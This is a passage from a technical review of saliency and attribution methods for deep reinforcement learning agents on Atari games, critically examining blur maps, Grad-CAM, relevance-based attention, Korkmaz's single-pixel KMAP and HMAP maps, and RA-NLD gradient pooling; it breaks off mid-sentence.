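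The maps alone do not settle this, because the blur affects only the current frame. An agent that already holds the ball's position and speed in memory would also show little response to a blurred ball. The play of a different agent gives better evidence. *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata, 2019) describes a fully trained Pong agent that, after the first round, won every point by hitting one high shot and then retreating to the lower right corner. A version trained for only 500,000 frames followed the ball.

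In Space Invaders, the actor's map highlighted one alien as a target, and the critic's map highlighted the same alien shortly before the shot landed. In Breakout, the critic's map was fairly dim until the agent began to dig a tunnel through the left edge of the wall. Within 20 frames that edge was bright, and it stayed bright for the next 70.

Maps of weaker agents helped identify likely faults. A Ms. Pac-Man agent's map highlighted the corridors but not the ghosts, which led Greydanus and colleagues to check the rewards and find that the agent received no penalty for being caught. In Enduro, a racing game, the map highlighted the distant mountains but not a nearby car. In Frostbite, where the player leaps between ice floes, it highlighted the goal at the top of the screen but not the next floe.

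Greydanus and colleagues also shrank the agents' memory by 1% at each step. In Pong and Breakout, this changed the policy most just before the ball reached the paddle. They concede that any disturbance might have its largest effect at that moment, so the result may reflect the timing of the change more than the agents' use of memory.

### A planted cue

One experiment tested the maps on agents trained with a planted cue. Each frame had an added row of "hint pixels" at the top, one for each action, and the lit pixel marked the action that a strong expert agent considered most probable. New agents learned to copy the expert from these frames, while control agents trained in the same way but with random hints. After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and it was impossible to tell from their play which had learned from the hints. In all three games, the maps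 highlighted the hint pixels for the agents that had received useful hints, and the control agents' maps were clearly different.

This is good evidence that the blur map can expose a strong, visible cue in a known place. However, *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) points out that Greydanus and colleagues verified a map only in this case, where they had inserted the feature themselves. Nobody has an independent account of what an ordinary trained agent's network computes. Maier and colleagues have rebuilt the Atari console as a differentiable program whose workings are fully known, but this provides a ground truth for the console, not for a policy trained on it.

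Greydanus and colleagues then asked 31 students which of two Breakout agents, one trained with useful hints and the other a control, had the more robust strategy. The students first watched plain videos, then the same videos with maps.

| Which agent is more robust? | Video only | Video with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |
| Agent with useful hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |

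The number of students who answered correctly rose from 11 to 18. When asked what the hinted agent mainly used, 67.7% named the ball after the plain video, and the same share named the hint pixels after seeing the map. The maps helped, but 13 of the 31 students still did not choose the control agent. The study had no group that watched the plain video twice, and it covered only one pair of agents, with an unusually obvious fault.

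### Faults that the score hid

Rosynski and colleagues mapped DQN-type and A3C agents on Breakout and Seaquest and found faults that nobody had deliberately introduced. Seaquest is a submarine game in which the player shoots fish, rescues divers and must surface for oxygen. Even the plain gradient maps, which were noisy, showed some structure. In Seaquest, the submarine was brighter in the map of the advantage stream and the oxygen bar was brighter in that of the value stream.

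Guided backpropagation helped the researchers find two programming errors in a duelling agent that scored about as much as a comparable agent without the errors. The agent's advantage map looked normal, but its value map was strong and chaotic. In the code, they found that one layer had the wrong connection and that the step merging the two streams was faulty. A blank map from another agent led them to layers that had stopped learning, and a third map helped them discover that they had stacked the input frames wrongly. These findings are more secure than most readings of maps because the researchers could check them against the code, but they are about how the network was built and provide little evidence of which features a sound policy uses.

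The researchers' interpretation of a Seaquest agent's strategy is less well supported. The agent stayed in one band of water and shot at whatever entered it. The attribution maps highlighted fish inside the band and barely highlighted fish elsewhere. The researchers infer that the agent would fail if fish began to swim diagonally. That may well be true, but they did not test it. Since the fish swim horizontally, a competent agent that stayed at one depth would also have little reason to respond to fish at other depths.

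The same agent's value map highlighted the oxygen bar, although the agent had never learned to surface. The network had apparently associated low oxygen with the end of the game, but not with any action. Because the state value cancels out of the action gap, the highlighted bar need not affect which action the agent chooses.

Weitkamp and colleagues drew the opposite inference from an oxygen bar that was not highlighted. They applied Grad-CAM to the actor of A3C agents in Pong, BeamRider and Seaquest, using frames from games that one of them had played by hand. Their Seaquest agent died for lack of oxygen, but the map did not highlight the bar. They suggest that the agent had never linked the bar to the end of the game. However, Grad-CAM also failed to highlight the bar in the maps of Rosynski and colleagues, while guided backpropagation did highlight it. Weitkamp and colleagues' map may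 therefore have missed a real sensitivity to the bar, or the sensitivity may have been in the critic, which they did not map.

The most interesting possible case of misplaced reliance is in BeamRider, a shooting game in which the player has three torpedoes, shown as icons in a corner of the screen. The agents fired all three at the start of a level, whatever the situation. When the human player saved the torpedoes, the attribution maps strongly highlighted the icons, and the fully trained agent chose an action that fires a torpedo in 219 of 300 such frames. Removing the icons from the image would have tested whether they triggered the shots. These frames were also unusual for the agent, because in its own games it had no torpedoes left after the start of a level.

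Some Grad-CAM maps had no clear interpretation. In one Pong map, Grad-CAM highlighted nearly everything except the ball, and in some Seaquest frames the highlights looked random. Weitkamp and colleagues suggest that the Pong map might still reflect a pattern and that the agent might have been indifferent between actions in the Seaquest frames. The Pong map could equally be an artefact, because Rosynski and colleagues often saw Grad-CAM invert its highlights.

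### Turning maps into numbers

Maps of a few chosen frames leave room for guesswork. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) described how a Breakout agent's relevance maps changed during a game. The ball and paddle were bright at first, then the tunnel, and finally a diffuse area above the wall, which stayed bright even when the ball was below it. The researchers also measured how much relevance the maps assigned to particular objects as training progressed.

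Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended this measurement to many agents. They use "attention" to mean an object's share of the relevance in a map. The calculation has two steps. Layer-wise relevance propagation first finds the set $S$ of units in the network's last hidden layer that account for 90% of the output's relevance. For each such unit $k$, a second pass gives a relevance $R^{(k)}_p(x)$ to every pixel $p$ of the input $x$. The score of an object $o$ that occupies the pixels $P_o$ is

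$$h(o)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{k\in S}R_k(x)\sum_{p\in P_o}R^{(k)}_p(x),$$

where $R_k(x)$ is the unit's own relevance to the output and $X$ is a set of 50 inputs. The positions of moving objects come from the console's memory. Because $X$ stays the same throughout training, any change in an object's score must come from the network's weights.

Ten agents were trained with each of four algorithms on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. DQN and its variant QR-DQN learn from a large store of past experience, called a replay buffer. A2C and PPO are actor-critic methods that learn from recent play. Early in training, all the Breakout agents' attention moved away from the bricks and the displayed score towards the ball and paddle, before their results noticeably improved. Later, the bricks' share of attention rose to about 60% for DQN and QR-DQN but stayed near 20% for A2C and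 PPO. Final scores do not explain this difference, since QR-DQN reached about 400 points, as did A2C and PPO, while DQN reached about 200.

The algorithms had distinct profiles in all four games. Separation between groups ranged from 0.80 in Pong to 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man, on a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation). The reported significance level of 0.01 is the lowest possible for a test with 99 random reshufflings.

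Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while A2C and PPO agents were almost unaffected. Changing a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks harmed none of them. The four algorithms differ in many ways, so this comparison does not show why the bricks matter to some agents. The researchers also ran an experiment in which they varied only the size of the replay buffer. With larger buffers, the bricks' share rose from about 25% to 60%, and DQN agents became more vulnerable to the colour change. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each setting had only three agents.

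This is the best evidence among these studies that a map can predict a failure. But the failure follows a visible change in the game's appearance, so the bricks are a shortcut feature. We can't infer from it whether a perturbation of 1/255 on the bricks would change the greedy action, or whether it would do so more easily than one elsewhere.

A custom version of Pong with two balls tested whether rewards shape the profile. When only returning the first ball earned points, that ball received the most attention. When returning the second ball also earned points, attention shifted to the second. In 100 trials where an agent could reach only one ball, agents mostly went for the one with the larger share of attention. Agents that earned nothing from the second ball still gave it some attention and sometimes played it. Swapping the balls' colours did not change this pattern.

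The main patterns also appeared with gradient maps, SmoothGrad and the blur method, but some details differed. In custom Pong, these three methods gave the agent's displayed score more weight than relevance propagation did. Beylier and colleagues suspect that the paddle's highlight spills over onto the score when the paddle is near the top wall. It is therefore hard to tell from a map whether an agent relies on the score. In many setups it cannot, because the usual preprocessing removes the score in most games, as Weitkamp and colleagues note. An object's size can also make a map misleading, since doubling the ball's size raised its share of the attribution even before training began.

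The three methods also placed more than 60% of their total attribution on the background, which Beylier and colleagues take as a reason to prefer relevance propagation. Because $\ell_\infty$ attacks use every pixel, the background could matter more than the labelled objects in a study of these attacks, and a profile that compares only those objects leaves it out. The gradient maps from Beylier and colleagues also differentiate the last hidden layer rather than the action gap, so they do not give the size of an attack.

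### Human gaze as a yardstick

Another way to judge a map is to compare it with where people look. Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, built a module into PPO agents that produces a map as the agent plays. They compared these maps with eye-tracking records of human players in six games, and the maps matched human gaze much better than chance. *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a comparison, also in six games, that fits the same kind of attention model to the play of agents and of four people.

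*CR-Eyes* (2026) describes an agent that must move a simulated gaze around the screen. In one case its gaze stayed on the point where the player's character first appears, and in another it rested on an empty area while the character was in the opposite corner. Such mismatches suggest where to look for a fault. A match with human gaze is weaker evidence, because human gaze shows what people need to see, not what the network computes.

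### Why a bright region need not be fragile

In Pong, even a sensible-looking map can be weak evidence of how an agent plays. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, mapped DQN agents and found the ball and both paddles bright, as expected of a player who aims past the opponent. But the agents could not return the ball once the researchers hid the opponent. The opponent follows the ball so closely that the heights of the two had a correlation of 99.6% in random play. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, report the same failure in a PPO agent whose map had convinced reviewers that it understood the game.

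Observational maps help identify features that a policy may depend on, such as a row of hint pixels, a torpedo icon, a score display or a patch of scenery at the edge of the screen. Confirming that the policy depends on one of these features requires an experiment like the one with the bricks. A feature's brightness on the map doesn't show whether it is fragile, because a good policy should respond strongly to whatever matters in the game.

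The hint pixels are the clearest case of misplaced reliance, but even they may not be fragile, because a change of one grey level would hardly hide which pixel was lit. Testing this requires altering pixels by a known amount and recording whether the greedy action changes.

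## Zeroing one pixel at a time

In 2021, Korkmaz tested agents trained with DDQN and SA-DDQN by setting one pixel of the screen to zero, recording the effect on the network's outputs, restoring the pixel and moving on to the next. The resulting maps use no gradients and show what happens to the decision when a pixel goes completely black. They can highlight entirely different pixels from a gradient map of the same state.

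### KMAP and HMAP

Let $Z_{ij}(s)$ be the image $s$ with the pixel at position $(i,j)$ set to zero. Korkmaz's main map, KMAP, gives that position the value

$$K(i,j)=Q(s,a^*(s))-Q(s,a_{ij}),\qquad a_{ij}=\arg\max_a Q(Z_{ij}(s),a).$$

The method blacks out one pixel, runs the network on the altered image and finds the action with the highest Q-value. The pixel's score is the Q-value of the original greedy action minus the Q-value of this action, both computed on the clean image. The score estimates how much future reward the agent would lose by acting on the altered image.

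Using the clean image for the lookup is right, because blacking out a pixel changes only what the agent receives, not the state of the game. Zhang and colleagues corrected an older attack on simulated robots in the same way. That attack judged each action by its Q-value at the perturbed observation, and it became more successful when they used the true state instead.

If zeroing a pixel leaves the greedy action unchanged, the formula subtracts a number from itself, so KMAP is zero there. Every other value is the greedy action's lead over another action. A single state's KMAP therefore has at most as many distinct values as there are actions, which is six in Pong. With only two actions, every pixel that changes the greedy action when zeroed has the same KMAP value, the action gap.

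Weighting by lost reward also deals with the problem Kos and Song raised about counting changed actions in Pong. If the network's Q-values are accurate, a pixel that only switches the agent between two equivalent actions should score close to zero.

The comparison map, HMAP, uses the whole distribution over actions. It converts the Q-values to probabilities $\pi(a|s)$ with a softmax and takes the cross-entropy between the distributions before and after zeroing:

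$$H(i,j)=-\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,\log\pi(a|Z_{ij}(s)).$$

Korkmaz's formula for the softmax includes a temperature, but the paper does not give its value.

Both maps take a lot of computation. An 84-by-84 image has 7,056 pixels, so each frame needs 7,056 forward passes through the network, plus one for the clean image. An episode of 2,000 decisions would take about 14 million passes. By comparison, the blur map of Greydanus and colleagues needed only 256 passes per frame. A program can skip pixels that are already black, since zeroing them changes nothing.

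### The toy policy under KMAP and HMAP

The toy policy with four pixels shows how much these maps can differ from the gradient map, which highlights pixels 1 and 2. The policy's action gap is 0.3 and is exactly linear in the pixels, so the effect of zeroing each pixel is easy to calculate. The HMAP values below use a temperature of 1.

| Pixel | Value | Derivative of the gap | Gap after zeroing | KMAP | HMAP |
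|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −15 | 7.8 | 0 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.71 |

KMAP marks pixels 3 and 4, which are nearly dark on the gradient map, but not pixels 1 and 2, which are bright there. Pixel 1 is already black in the image, so zeroing it changes nothing. Pixel 2 has a negative derivative, so darkening it widens the gap and makes the original action harder to change. An attacker would brighten pixel 2, but KMAP only sets pixels to zero.

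HMAP is brightest at pixel 2, where zeroing makes the policy almost certain of the action it would have taken anyway. This happens because HMAP uses cross-entropy, which measures how much the distribution changes, whether the change favours the greedy action or a rival. Korkmaz makes a similar criticism of HMAP and prefers KMAP because differences between softmax distributions need not correspond to different decisions.

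HMAP also gives pixel 1 a value of 0.68, although zeroing that pixel has no effect. The cross-entropy of a distribution with itself is its entropy, which is positive whenever the policy gives positive probability to more than one action. Every value on the map therefore includes the entropy of the original policy. Subtracting it leaves the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and the toy values become 0, 2.64, 0.12 and 0.03.

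### The effect of using zero as the replacement value

Since the pixels run from 0 to 1, zeroing lowers pixel $i$ by its full value $s_i$. For two actions and a linear gap with derivatives $g_i$, the action changes exactly when

$$s_i\,g_i>G(s).$$

In the toy policy, the products $s_i g_i$ are $(0,\ -7.5,\ 1,\ 0.5)$, the same as the integrated gradients with a black baseline. KMAP marks the pixels whose product exceeds the gap. For a nearly linear network, the signed gradient and the pixel values would therefore approximate KMAP well with a tiny fraction of the computation, using one such comparison for each rival action. Where the network is not linear, KMAP has the advantage of being exact for the change it makes. It would detect a hidden unit that switches on when a pixel goes black, which a gradient at the clean image can miss.

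The condition also explains a bias towards bright parts of the screen. Zeroing changes a white pixel by the whole intensity range and a dark grey one by a small part of it, so the white pixel is more likely to appear on the map if the policy is equally sensitive to both. A black background is always blank on the map because zeroing doesn't change it.

Replacing pixels with white reverses the outcome for the toy policy. Raising pixel 2 from 0.5 to 1 lowers the gap by 7.5 and changes the action, while brightening any other pixel widens the gap. A white-replacement KMAP would mark only pixel 2, and pixel 1 appears on neither this map nor the zeroing one.

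In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) let an attacker choose both the pixel and its new value. An 84-by-84 image with 256 grey levels has about 1.8 million such combinations, and they searched them with a genetic algorithm limited to 400 queries per frame. The algorithm uses only the policy's outputs and searches for a change that makes another action more probable than the original one. They tested policies trained with DQN and three other algorithms on six games, and attacked only frames in which the policy was more confident than average.

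In Breakout, changing a single pixel per attacked frame cut the reward of all four policies by more than half. With a stricter rule for choosing frames, the attack changed an average of six frames out of 535 and reduced the DQN agent's score from 224 to 13.7. In most of the games, changing four pixels was enough to defeat the policies almost completely. These results are independent evidence that changing a single pixel can alter a standard policy's decisions and lower its reward. Qu and colleagues did not test the particular locations that KMAP identifies or any adversarially trained policies.

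They also found that a pixel that worked on one frame was a good starting point for the next, and sometimes worked there without further search. Sensitive pixels therefore seem to persist for a while, which partly justifies adding up single-pixel maps over a stretch of play.

Because KMAP tests each pixel separately, it can be blank even when changing several pixels at once would change the action. Suppose the toy policy's gap were 1.1 instead of 0.3. Zeroing pixel 3 would leave a gap of 0.1 and zeroing pixel 4 a gap of 0.6, so KMAP would be blank. But zeroing both would change the action, and so would changing pixels 2, 3 and 4 by about 16 grey levels each in the right directions.

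KMAP is brightest where blacking out a pixel changes the action to one with a much lower value, so its brightness doesn't show how easy an attack would be. In a state where the best two actions have nearly equal values, almost any disturbance could change the choice, but each marked pixel would score only the tiny difference between those values.

### Where the maps concentrate

Korkmaz drew maps for one standard and one adversarially trained policy in each of three games.

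In RoadRunner, the standard policy's KMAP concentrated on several rows in a part of the screen that the agent cannot visit, while the adversarially trained policy's map concentrated on a column elsewhere. The rows are more surprising because a black dot in scenery that the player never enters should not affect how it runs, yet it evidently changed the greedy action. If the scenery is lighter than the road, the brightness bias may explain why those pixels appear on the map before others of equal sensitivity, but the network must still respond to them.

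In BankHeist, both maps highlighted a small block that Korkmaz identifies as the fuel gauge, and she concludes that adversarial training did not remove this vulnerability. But a competent policy should respond to the gauge, because the player loses a life when the fuel runs out. A black pixel inside the gauge might look like a slightly emptier tank.

Both blocks are 5 by 3 pixels, but they have no pixel in common. The standard policy's block covers coordinates 3–7 and 23–25, and the adversarially trained policy's covers 6–10 and 29–31. If both agents received the same picture, they were responding to different parts of the gauge or its surroundings. But the screen may have been cropped or shrunk differently for each agent, in which case the maps can't be compared pixel by pixel. This is worth checking because *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) reports that Zhang and colleagues' agents play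 in a simpler configuration of the Atari games than the traditional one. Korkmaz does not describe her agents' preprocessing.

In Freeway, the standard policy's map lay on the part of the screen where the agent plays, while the adversarially trained policy's map was a regular grid. Korkmaz hypothesises from this contrast that adversarial training separates vulnerability from the features that matter for good play.

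The other two games do not fit this hypothesis well. The standard RoadRunner policy was sensitive to an area irrelevant to play, and the adversarially trained BankHeist policy was sensitive to a gauge that is very important to play.

The grid may also come from the way the network's filters move across the image. In the networks of Zhang and colleagues, the first layer slides an 8-by-8 filter across the image in steps of four pixels, and the second layer moves in steps of two over the first layer's output. The same weights therefore repeat every four or eight pixels. On a uniform stretch of road, a few large weights could produce equally spaced marks that correspond to nothing in the picture. This explanation would be quite likely if the grid's spacing were four or eight pixels, but Korkmaz does not report the spacing.

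### Counting the pixels

Korkmaz also summarises each map with two numbers, for these three games and for Pong. The sparsity score is the sum of the map's values divided by their Euclidean length:

$$S(K)=\frac{\|K\|_1}{\|K\|_2}.$$

If $n$ pixels share the same positive value and the rest are zero, the score is $n/\sqrt{n}=\sqrt{n}$. The squared score can therefore serve as an effective pixel count. When the values are unequal, it gives the number of equally bright pixels that would produce the same score. For the toy policy's KMAP, the squared score is exactly 2.

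The entropy score uses a softmax to turn the map into a probability distribution over pixels, then takes its entropy. The score ranges from 0, when one pixel has all the weight, to $\ln 7{,}056=8.8616$, when all pixels have equal weight. The table gives Korkmaz's scores, with the sparsity scores rounded. The effective counts are calculated from her published scores and do not appear in her paper.

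| Game | Training | KMAP sparsity score | Effective pixels | KMAP entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Standard | 53.73 | 2,887 | 8.8287 |
| Freeway | Adversarial | 20.46 | 419 | 0.0807 |
| BankHeist | Standard | 38.41 | 1,475 | 0.0055 |
| BankHeist | Adversarial | 4.88 | 24 | 1.5 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| RoadRunner | Standard | 33.15 | 1,099 | 1.2346 |
| RoadRunner | Adversarial | 11.32 | 128 | 0.6973 |
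| Pong | Standard | 49.80 | 2,480 | 8.8615 |
| Pong | Adversarial | 1.95 | 4 | 8.5658 |

The effective count falls in every game, by a factor of about 7 in Freeway and 650 in Pong. This is the clearest pattern in the KMAP results.

The counts can also be used to roughly check the descriptions. In RoadRunner, 1,099 pixels would fill about 13 rows and 128 would fill one and a half columns, which matches the heatmaps well. In BankHeist, the adversarially trained policy's count of 24 is close to the 15 pixels in its highlighted block, but the standard policy's map is spread over the equivalent of 1,475 pixels. The similarity Korkmaz notes must therefore be limited to the brightest spot. In Freeway, 2,887 pixels are 41% of the screen, far more than the narrow track of one chicken. Either the standard policy's map covers most of the road or the track stands out against a wide, fainter background.

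The entropy score is much less useful because it depends on the scale of the Q-values. For the toy policy's KMAP, $(0,\ 0,\ 0.3,\ 0.3)$, the entropy is 1.375, which corresponds to 3.96 equally weighted pixels. Multiplying every Q-value by 100 leaves the policy's choices and the sparsity score unchanged, but the entropy drops to 0.69, which corresponds to two pixels.

This explains how BankHeist can have both an entropy of 0.0055 and an effective count of 1,475. An entropy that low requires the brightest pixel to exceed every other by at least 7.3 units of Q-value. The softmax then gives that pixel more than 99.9% of the weight, even though many others have substantial values. Dividing the whole map by a large enough number would raise the entropy almost to its maximum without changing the pattern.

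In Pong the discrepancy goes the other way. The adversarially trained policy's entropy corresponds to about 5,200 pixels, while its sparsity score corresponds to four. A map with a value of 5 at four pixels and zero everywhere else would have a sparsity score of 2 and an entropy of about 8.55, close to both published figures. The softmax gives each of the four pixels nearly 150 times as much weight as a blank one, but there are over 7,000 blank pixels, so together they hold most of the weight. The effective count of four describes such a map far better than the entropy does.

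| Game | HMAP sparsity, standard | HMAP sparsity, adversarial | HMAP entropy, standard | HMAP entropy, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 83.9999 | 83.91587 | 8.8616 | 0.5677 |
| BankHeist | 83.99999 | 83.99994 | 8.8616 | 0.54405 |
| RoadRunner | 83.999992 | 83.999993 | 8.8610 | 8.8608 |
| Pong | 83.99999 | 83.9999 | 8.8616 | 8.8615 |

For a map of 7,056 positions, the sparsity score has a maximum of $\sqrt{7{,}056}=84$, which it reaches when every position has the same value. All the HMAP scores are just below this maximum, so in seven of the eight maps, values typically differ from the map's average by less than 0.2%. Only the adversarially trained Freeway policy's map varies more, by about 4.5%. The two RoadRunner scores differ in the sixth decimal place. Korkmaz acknowledges that the sparsity score barely separates the two kinds of training here, and that the entropy score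 separates them in only half the games.

The floor in the HMAP formula is the likely cause. If most pixels hardly change the distribution when zeroed individually, most of the map is the same entropy value repeated. Subtracting that entropy would have let the sparsity score measure the pixels' effects.

The HMAP scores also help show how many frames went into a map. Korkmaz's algorithms add each new value to a running total, but the formulas are for a single state. For the adversarially trained BankHeist policy, the sparsity score implies that values typically lie within about 0.12% of their average, while the entropy of 0.544 requires the highest value to exceed the average by at least 8.3. Both can be true only if the average is around 80 or more. In a single frame, a pixel whose removal has no effect cannot score above 2.9, the natural logarithm of 18, which is the number of actions an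 Atari joystick allows. This map, at least, must therefore be a total over dozens of frames.

This makes the entropy score still harder to interpret. Doubling the number of similar frames doubles every value and lowers the entropy, even if the policy stays the same. A difference in entropy between two agents could come from longer episodes, larger Q-values or a different pattern of sensitivity.

### Does adversarial training create new non-robust features?

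Korkmaz concludes that adversarial training removes sensitivity to some features and creates sensitivity to others, though her wording varies. In the abstract of a 2021 workshop version, *Non-Robust Feature Mapping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, she presents the algorithms as a way to map non-robust features and claims that the new ones are "more intrinsic to the adversarial training". In the abstract of the longer paper, she says only that she compares the sensitivities of the two kinds of policy. She refers to new non-robust features in that paper's introduction, and simply to a new set of features in its conclusion.

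The effective counts are good evidence that sensitivity was removed, although they measure how concentrated a map is rather than how bright it is. The tables do not include a total for each map or the share of pixels that changed the action, either of which would have measured the amount of sensitivity directly.

One would also expect concentration from successful adversarial training. Fewer single-pixel changes should alter the action, whether SA-DDQN widens the action gap or makes the network less sensitive to the pixels. Where the gap is wider, the few changes that still alter the action will have a higher KMAP value. A map with a few very bright pixels may therefore belong to the more robust policy.

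Brightness is also hard to compare between the two kinds of training because every non-zero KMAP value depends on an estimate of a non-optimal action's value. *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function for Non-Optimal Actions* (Korkmaz, 2021) found that adversarially trained policies make these estimates less accurately than standard ones. A bright pixel could therefore reflect either a large real loss of reward or a poor estimate of the other action's value.

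The evidence for newly created sensitivity is the column in RoadRunner and the grid in Freeway, which appear where the standard policy's maps are not concentrated. These patterns show that the two agents in each pair differ, but attributing the difference to adversarial training requires knowing how much the maps of two standard agents differ when they start from different random weights. Korkmaz reports testing the trained policies over 10 episodes, but does not say how many policies or random seeds she used for each training method. The figures show one policy of each kind per game.

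Results can vary widely between training runs in reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 agents per method on three simulated robot tasks to show that their results on those tasks did not depend on lucky runs. Their Atari training settings differ between methods in more than the penalty. For RoadRunner, the standard agent updates its older copy of the network every 2,000 steps and the SA-DDQN agent every 32,000. If Korkmaz used the same settings, something other than the penalty could have caused the column. Mapping several agents of each kind on the same frames would give a fairer comparison.

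Even a reliable difference would be weak evidence about the perturbations that SA-DDQN training is meant to resist. Zeroing a white pixel changes it by 255 grey levels, whereas the training radius of 1/255 allows a change of only one level. The four effective pixels in Pong are therefore compatible with Zhang and colleagues' certificates for all of their Pong agent's actions. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* reports that the agents Zhang and colleagues released are much harder to attack than standard ones, so any new sensitivities have not cancelled out the benefit within the training radius.

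Limiting KMAP to changes of 1/255 would not solve this, because changing a single pixel by so little rarely alters a decision. In the toy policy, the most harmful change of that size lowers the gap by only 0.06, so the map would be blank. Korkmaz studies small perturbations separately in the same paper, by analysing the spatial frequencies of the smallest ones that change the action.

If single-pixel zeroing is taken as the set of allowed changes in Ilyas and colleagues' definition, the fuel gauge might be a useful, non-robust feature, since it carries information the driver needs and one black pixel can change the decision. The experiment doesn't establish that the grid, the column or the rows ever helped the policy to play. The maps show where a black dot changes the action, which is a weaker finding than showing where the non-robust features are.

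## Pooling gradients over whole episodes

Gradients can cancel when added up over many frames, because the derivative at a pixel may be positive in one frame and negative in the next. KMAP values are never negative, so adding up their maps avoids this problem. Korkmaz (2024) pools gradients without this cancellation, using a method called RA-NLD ("Robustness Analysis via Non-Lipschitz Directions"). RA-NLD takes one gradient from every state the agent visits and returns a single image, the principal direction, which shows the main pattern these gradients share. It is the main gradient-based method for mapping what Korkmaz calls the non-robust features of a policy.

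### From many gradients to one image

In each visited state $s_i$, RA-NLD computes $g_i$, the gradient of the softmax cross-entropy loss with respect to every pixel. An FGSM attack on that frame would use the same gradient.

The next step multiplies each gradient by itself to form an outer product, $g_ig_i^\top$. This is a square matrix with a row and a column for every pixel, and its entry for pixels $p$ and $q$ is the product of the two derivatives. Averaging over the $n$ states gives

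$$L(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}g_i\,g_i^\top.$$

The principal direction $v_S$ is the unit vector along which the gradients have the largest mean squared component:

$$v_S=\arg\max_{\|z\|_2=1}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z^\top g_i)^2=\arg\max_{\|z\|_2=1}z^\top L(S)\,z.$$

This vector is the eigenvector of $L(S)$ with the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_1$, by a standard result of linear algebra. It has one entry per input pixel, so RA-NLD can display it as an image with the same shape as the screen.

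Two states with two pixels are enough to show why the method squares the gradients. Let the gradients be $(3,1)$ and $(-3,1)$. Their average is $(0,1)$, which suggests that only pixel 2 matters. The average outer product is

$$L=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}9&3\\3&1\end{pmatrix}+\frac12\begin{pmatrix}9&-3\\-3&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}9&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

so the principal direction is $(1,0)$, and pixel 1 stands out as it should. The eigenvalue of 9 is 90% of the matrix's total of 10, which means that this one direction accounts for 90% of the squared length of the gradients.

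This takes much less computation than KMAP, since each state needs one backward pass instead of 7,056 forward passes. The matrix for an 84-by-84 image has almost 50 million entries, but a program does not need to store it. It can start from any vector $z$, replace it with $\sum_i(g_i^\top z)\,g_i$, rescale to unit length and repeat until the vector stops changing. The principal direction is therefore a weighted sum of the gradients. States with longer gradients count for more, in proportion to the square of the gradient's length.

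Korkmaz calls the result the first principal component of the gradients. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first, but RA-NLD does not, so the image will mostly show any pattern that all the gradients share. Keeping the average is sensible in a study of vulnerability, because an attacker can use a constant sensitivity as well as a varying one.

Adding $\epsilon v_S$ to every frame changes the loss in state $s_i$ by about $\epsilon\,g_i^\top v_S$, and the root mean square of these changes is $\epsilon\sqrt{\lambda_1}$, where $\lambda_1$ is the eigenvalue of $v_S$. To first order, no other fixed pattern of the same Euclidean length gives a larger value. But the pattern may raise the loss in some states and lower it in others, where it makes the policy more certain of its action. An attacker who had to add one fixed pattern to every frame would do better with the average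 gradient, which gives the largest average rise in loss. In the two-pixel example, this attacker would change pixel 2. Changing the pixel that RA-NLD marks would help only if the attacker could choose the sign separately in each state.

### What "non-Lipschitz" means

Korkmaz defines an $\epsilon$-non-Lipschitz direction in state $s$ as the unit vector $w$ that maximises

$$\max_a Q(s+\epsilon w,a)-Q(s+\epsilon w,a^*(s)),$$

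the lead that some action gains over the originally greedy one after a step of length $\epsilon$. RA-NLD uses the softmax gradient as an approximation to this direction.

The name is imprecise, and "direction of greatest sensitivity" would describe the definition better, because every Q-value is Lipschitz in every direction. A function is Lipschitz if there is a constant $K$ such that moving the input by a distance $d$ never moves the output by more than $Kd$. Korkmaz uses the duelling architecture of Wang and colleagues, which consists of convolutional and fully connected layers with rectifiers between them. Each of these layers is linear apart from an added constant, so it stretches distances by at most a fixed factor. The same is true of the final step, which combines the value and the advantages linearly, and rectifiers never stretch distances. Multiplying the factors therefore gives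 a valid $K$ for the whole network.

The definition also sets no minimum level of sensitivity, so a maximum exists in every state of every policy, however insensitive the policy is. Suppose a certificate guarantees that no change of up to 1/255 per pixel can alter the action in some state. Any step of Euclidean length 1/255 stays within that limit, so the expression above is zero for every direction $w$. The softmax gradient in the same state is generally not zero, and RA-NLD would still produce an image from it. An image from RA-NLD is therefore not in itself a sign of weakness. The eigenvalue would give some indication of the level of sensitivity, but scaling the vector to unit length removes that information from the image, and Korkmaz does not report the eigenvalue.

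An earlier paper by the same author, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021), uses a stricter definition. It calls a direction highly sensitive if a small step along it significantly reduces the agent's expected reward while random steps of the same size do not. It measures reward rather than a change in action because reinforcement learning has no ground-truth label for the correct action. RA-NLD requires neither a loss of reward nor a comparison with random steps, so its images show what changes the network's preferences, whether or not the change affects the agent's reward.

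### The feature correlation quotient

To compare the images from two sets of states, Korkmaz defines the feature correlation quotient,

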